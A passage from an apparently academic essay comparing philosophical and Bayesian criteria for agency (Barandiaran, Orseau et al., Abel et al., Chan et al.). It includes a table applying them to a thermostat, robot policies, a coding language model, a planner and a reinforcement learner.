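- *Individuality*. The system itself produces the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*. The system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- *Normativity*. It regulates its activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail on its own terms.

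A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it maintains its own membrane and has to eat to survive. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person but follow no norm, so they are not actions. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, judge a system only by its behaviour. They compare two explanations, one in which the system pursues some goal and one in which it is a "device" that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. If they consider both equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

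$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goals})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goals}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{rules})}$$

They tested this with a triangle that moved around a grid. The possible goals were four coloured balloons, and the possible rules depended only on the triangle's last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the explanation that it had a goal was about 900 times as likely as the explanation that it was following a rule. When it ran in circles, the rule explanation was over 200 million times as likely. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

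The result depends on which goals are on the list. If the list had included "run in circles", the circling triangle might have looked like an agent too. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's assumptions. They suggest giving complicated goals and rules less weight, so that an explanation has to be simple as well as accurate.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. Applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle: where the boundary lies, which variables to include in a causal account of the actions, which goals are meaningful, and which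 changes count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the "goal" of doing so. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

The table applies the criteria to five systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat, but most of the other verdicts come from applying the criteria to new cases.

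| System | Four marks of agency | Own identity and norms | Better explained by a goal or a rule | What the choice of frame decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Direct impact and a measurable objective, but a fully specified rule and no planning | No | About equal | Whether keeping a temperature is a meaningful goal |
| Robot policy cloned from demonstrations | Direct impact, but less of the others because the demonstrations show it how to act | No | A goal if it copes with new situations, a rule if it repeats habits | Whether responding to a new situation is adaptation |
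| Language model prompted to fix a bug | All four, if nobody has to approve its commands | No | Usually a goal | Whether the scaffold and conversation are part of the agent |
| Planner with a goal picture | All four, though it plans only a short way ahead | No | A goal | Whether a picture supplied by someone else is its own goal |
| Reinforcement learner that still learns | All four, within its task | No | A rule at first, a goal once it does well | Whether its learning rule is just a fixed response to its history |

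### Why the verdicts differ

Every entry in the column on identity and norms is "no", including the reinforcement learner's, because people draw the boundaries of these machines and decide what counts as success. The can-collecting robot, for example, loses 3 points when its battery runs flat only because a designer chose that number. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, so a machine that maintained itself and acted to keep itself going might qualify. But their criterion doesn't support the claim that learning from reward produces agents, because a reward set by a designer is the kind of norm they exclude.

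Chan and colleagues want to anticipate harm, and it hardly matters for that purpose whose goal a system pursues. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files does the same damage whether its goal came from a prompt, a picture or a reward. Their marks of agency can therefore apply fully to systems that Barandiaran and colleagues would not count as agents.

The criteria disagree about the thermostat for another reason. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. Chan and colleagues also consider how much the designer had to specify and how far ahead the system plans, and the thermostat scores low for agency on both.

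Under Orseau and colleagues' test, a complex system can count as an agent even if it only reacts to its input. AlphaGo's policy network can choose moves without looking ahead, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. But describing its mechanism would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. For the same reason, a cloned policy can count as an agent even though it never received a reward. The cloned robot policies that grasped at objects regardless of their instructions would count as devices when they did so, because the habit predicts their behavior better than the instruction does.

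The reinforcement learner is the only one of the five that clearly meets Sutton's requirements for both reward and continual learning. Yet early in training it may look least like an agent, because a learner that is mostly exploring may act almost at random. When the triangle in the grid moved at random, Orseau and colleagues' method gave a 92% probability that it was a device.

Barandiaran and colleagues would object to the idea that all this depends on a frame. They argue that if an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, then that observer, also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that real agents must draw their own boundaries. But a frame need not involve an observer. A train's speed depends on what it is measured against, but the train has a speed relative to the track even if nobody is watching. Similarly, it could be a fact that a coding agent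 is adaptive relative to one boundary and not another.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that people might choose a frame by how well it predicts and explains. The best frame would then depend on the question. To predict what a coding agent will do after a failed test, one should count the conversation as part of the agent, because the next command depends on it. Someone asking whether the agent will be better at its job in a year should look at what it can carry from one conversation to the next, in its notes or weights.
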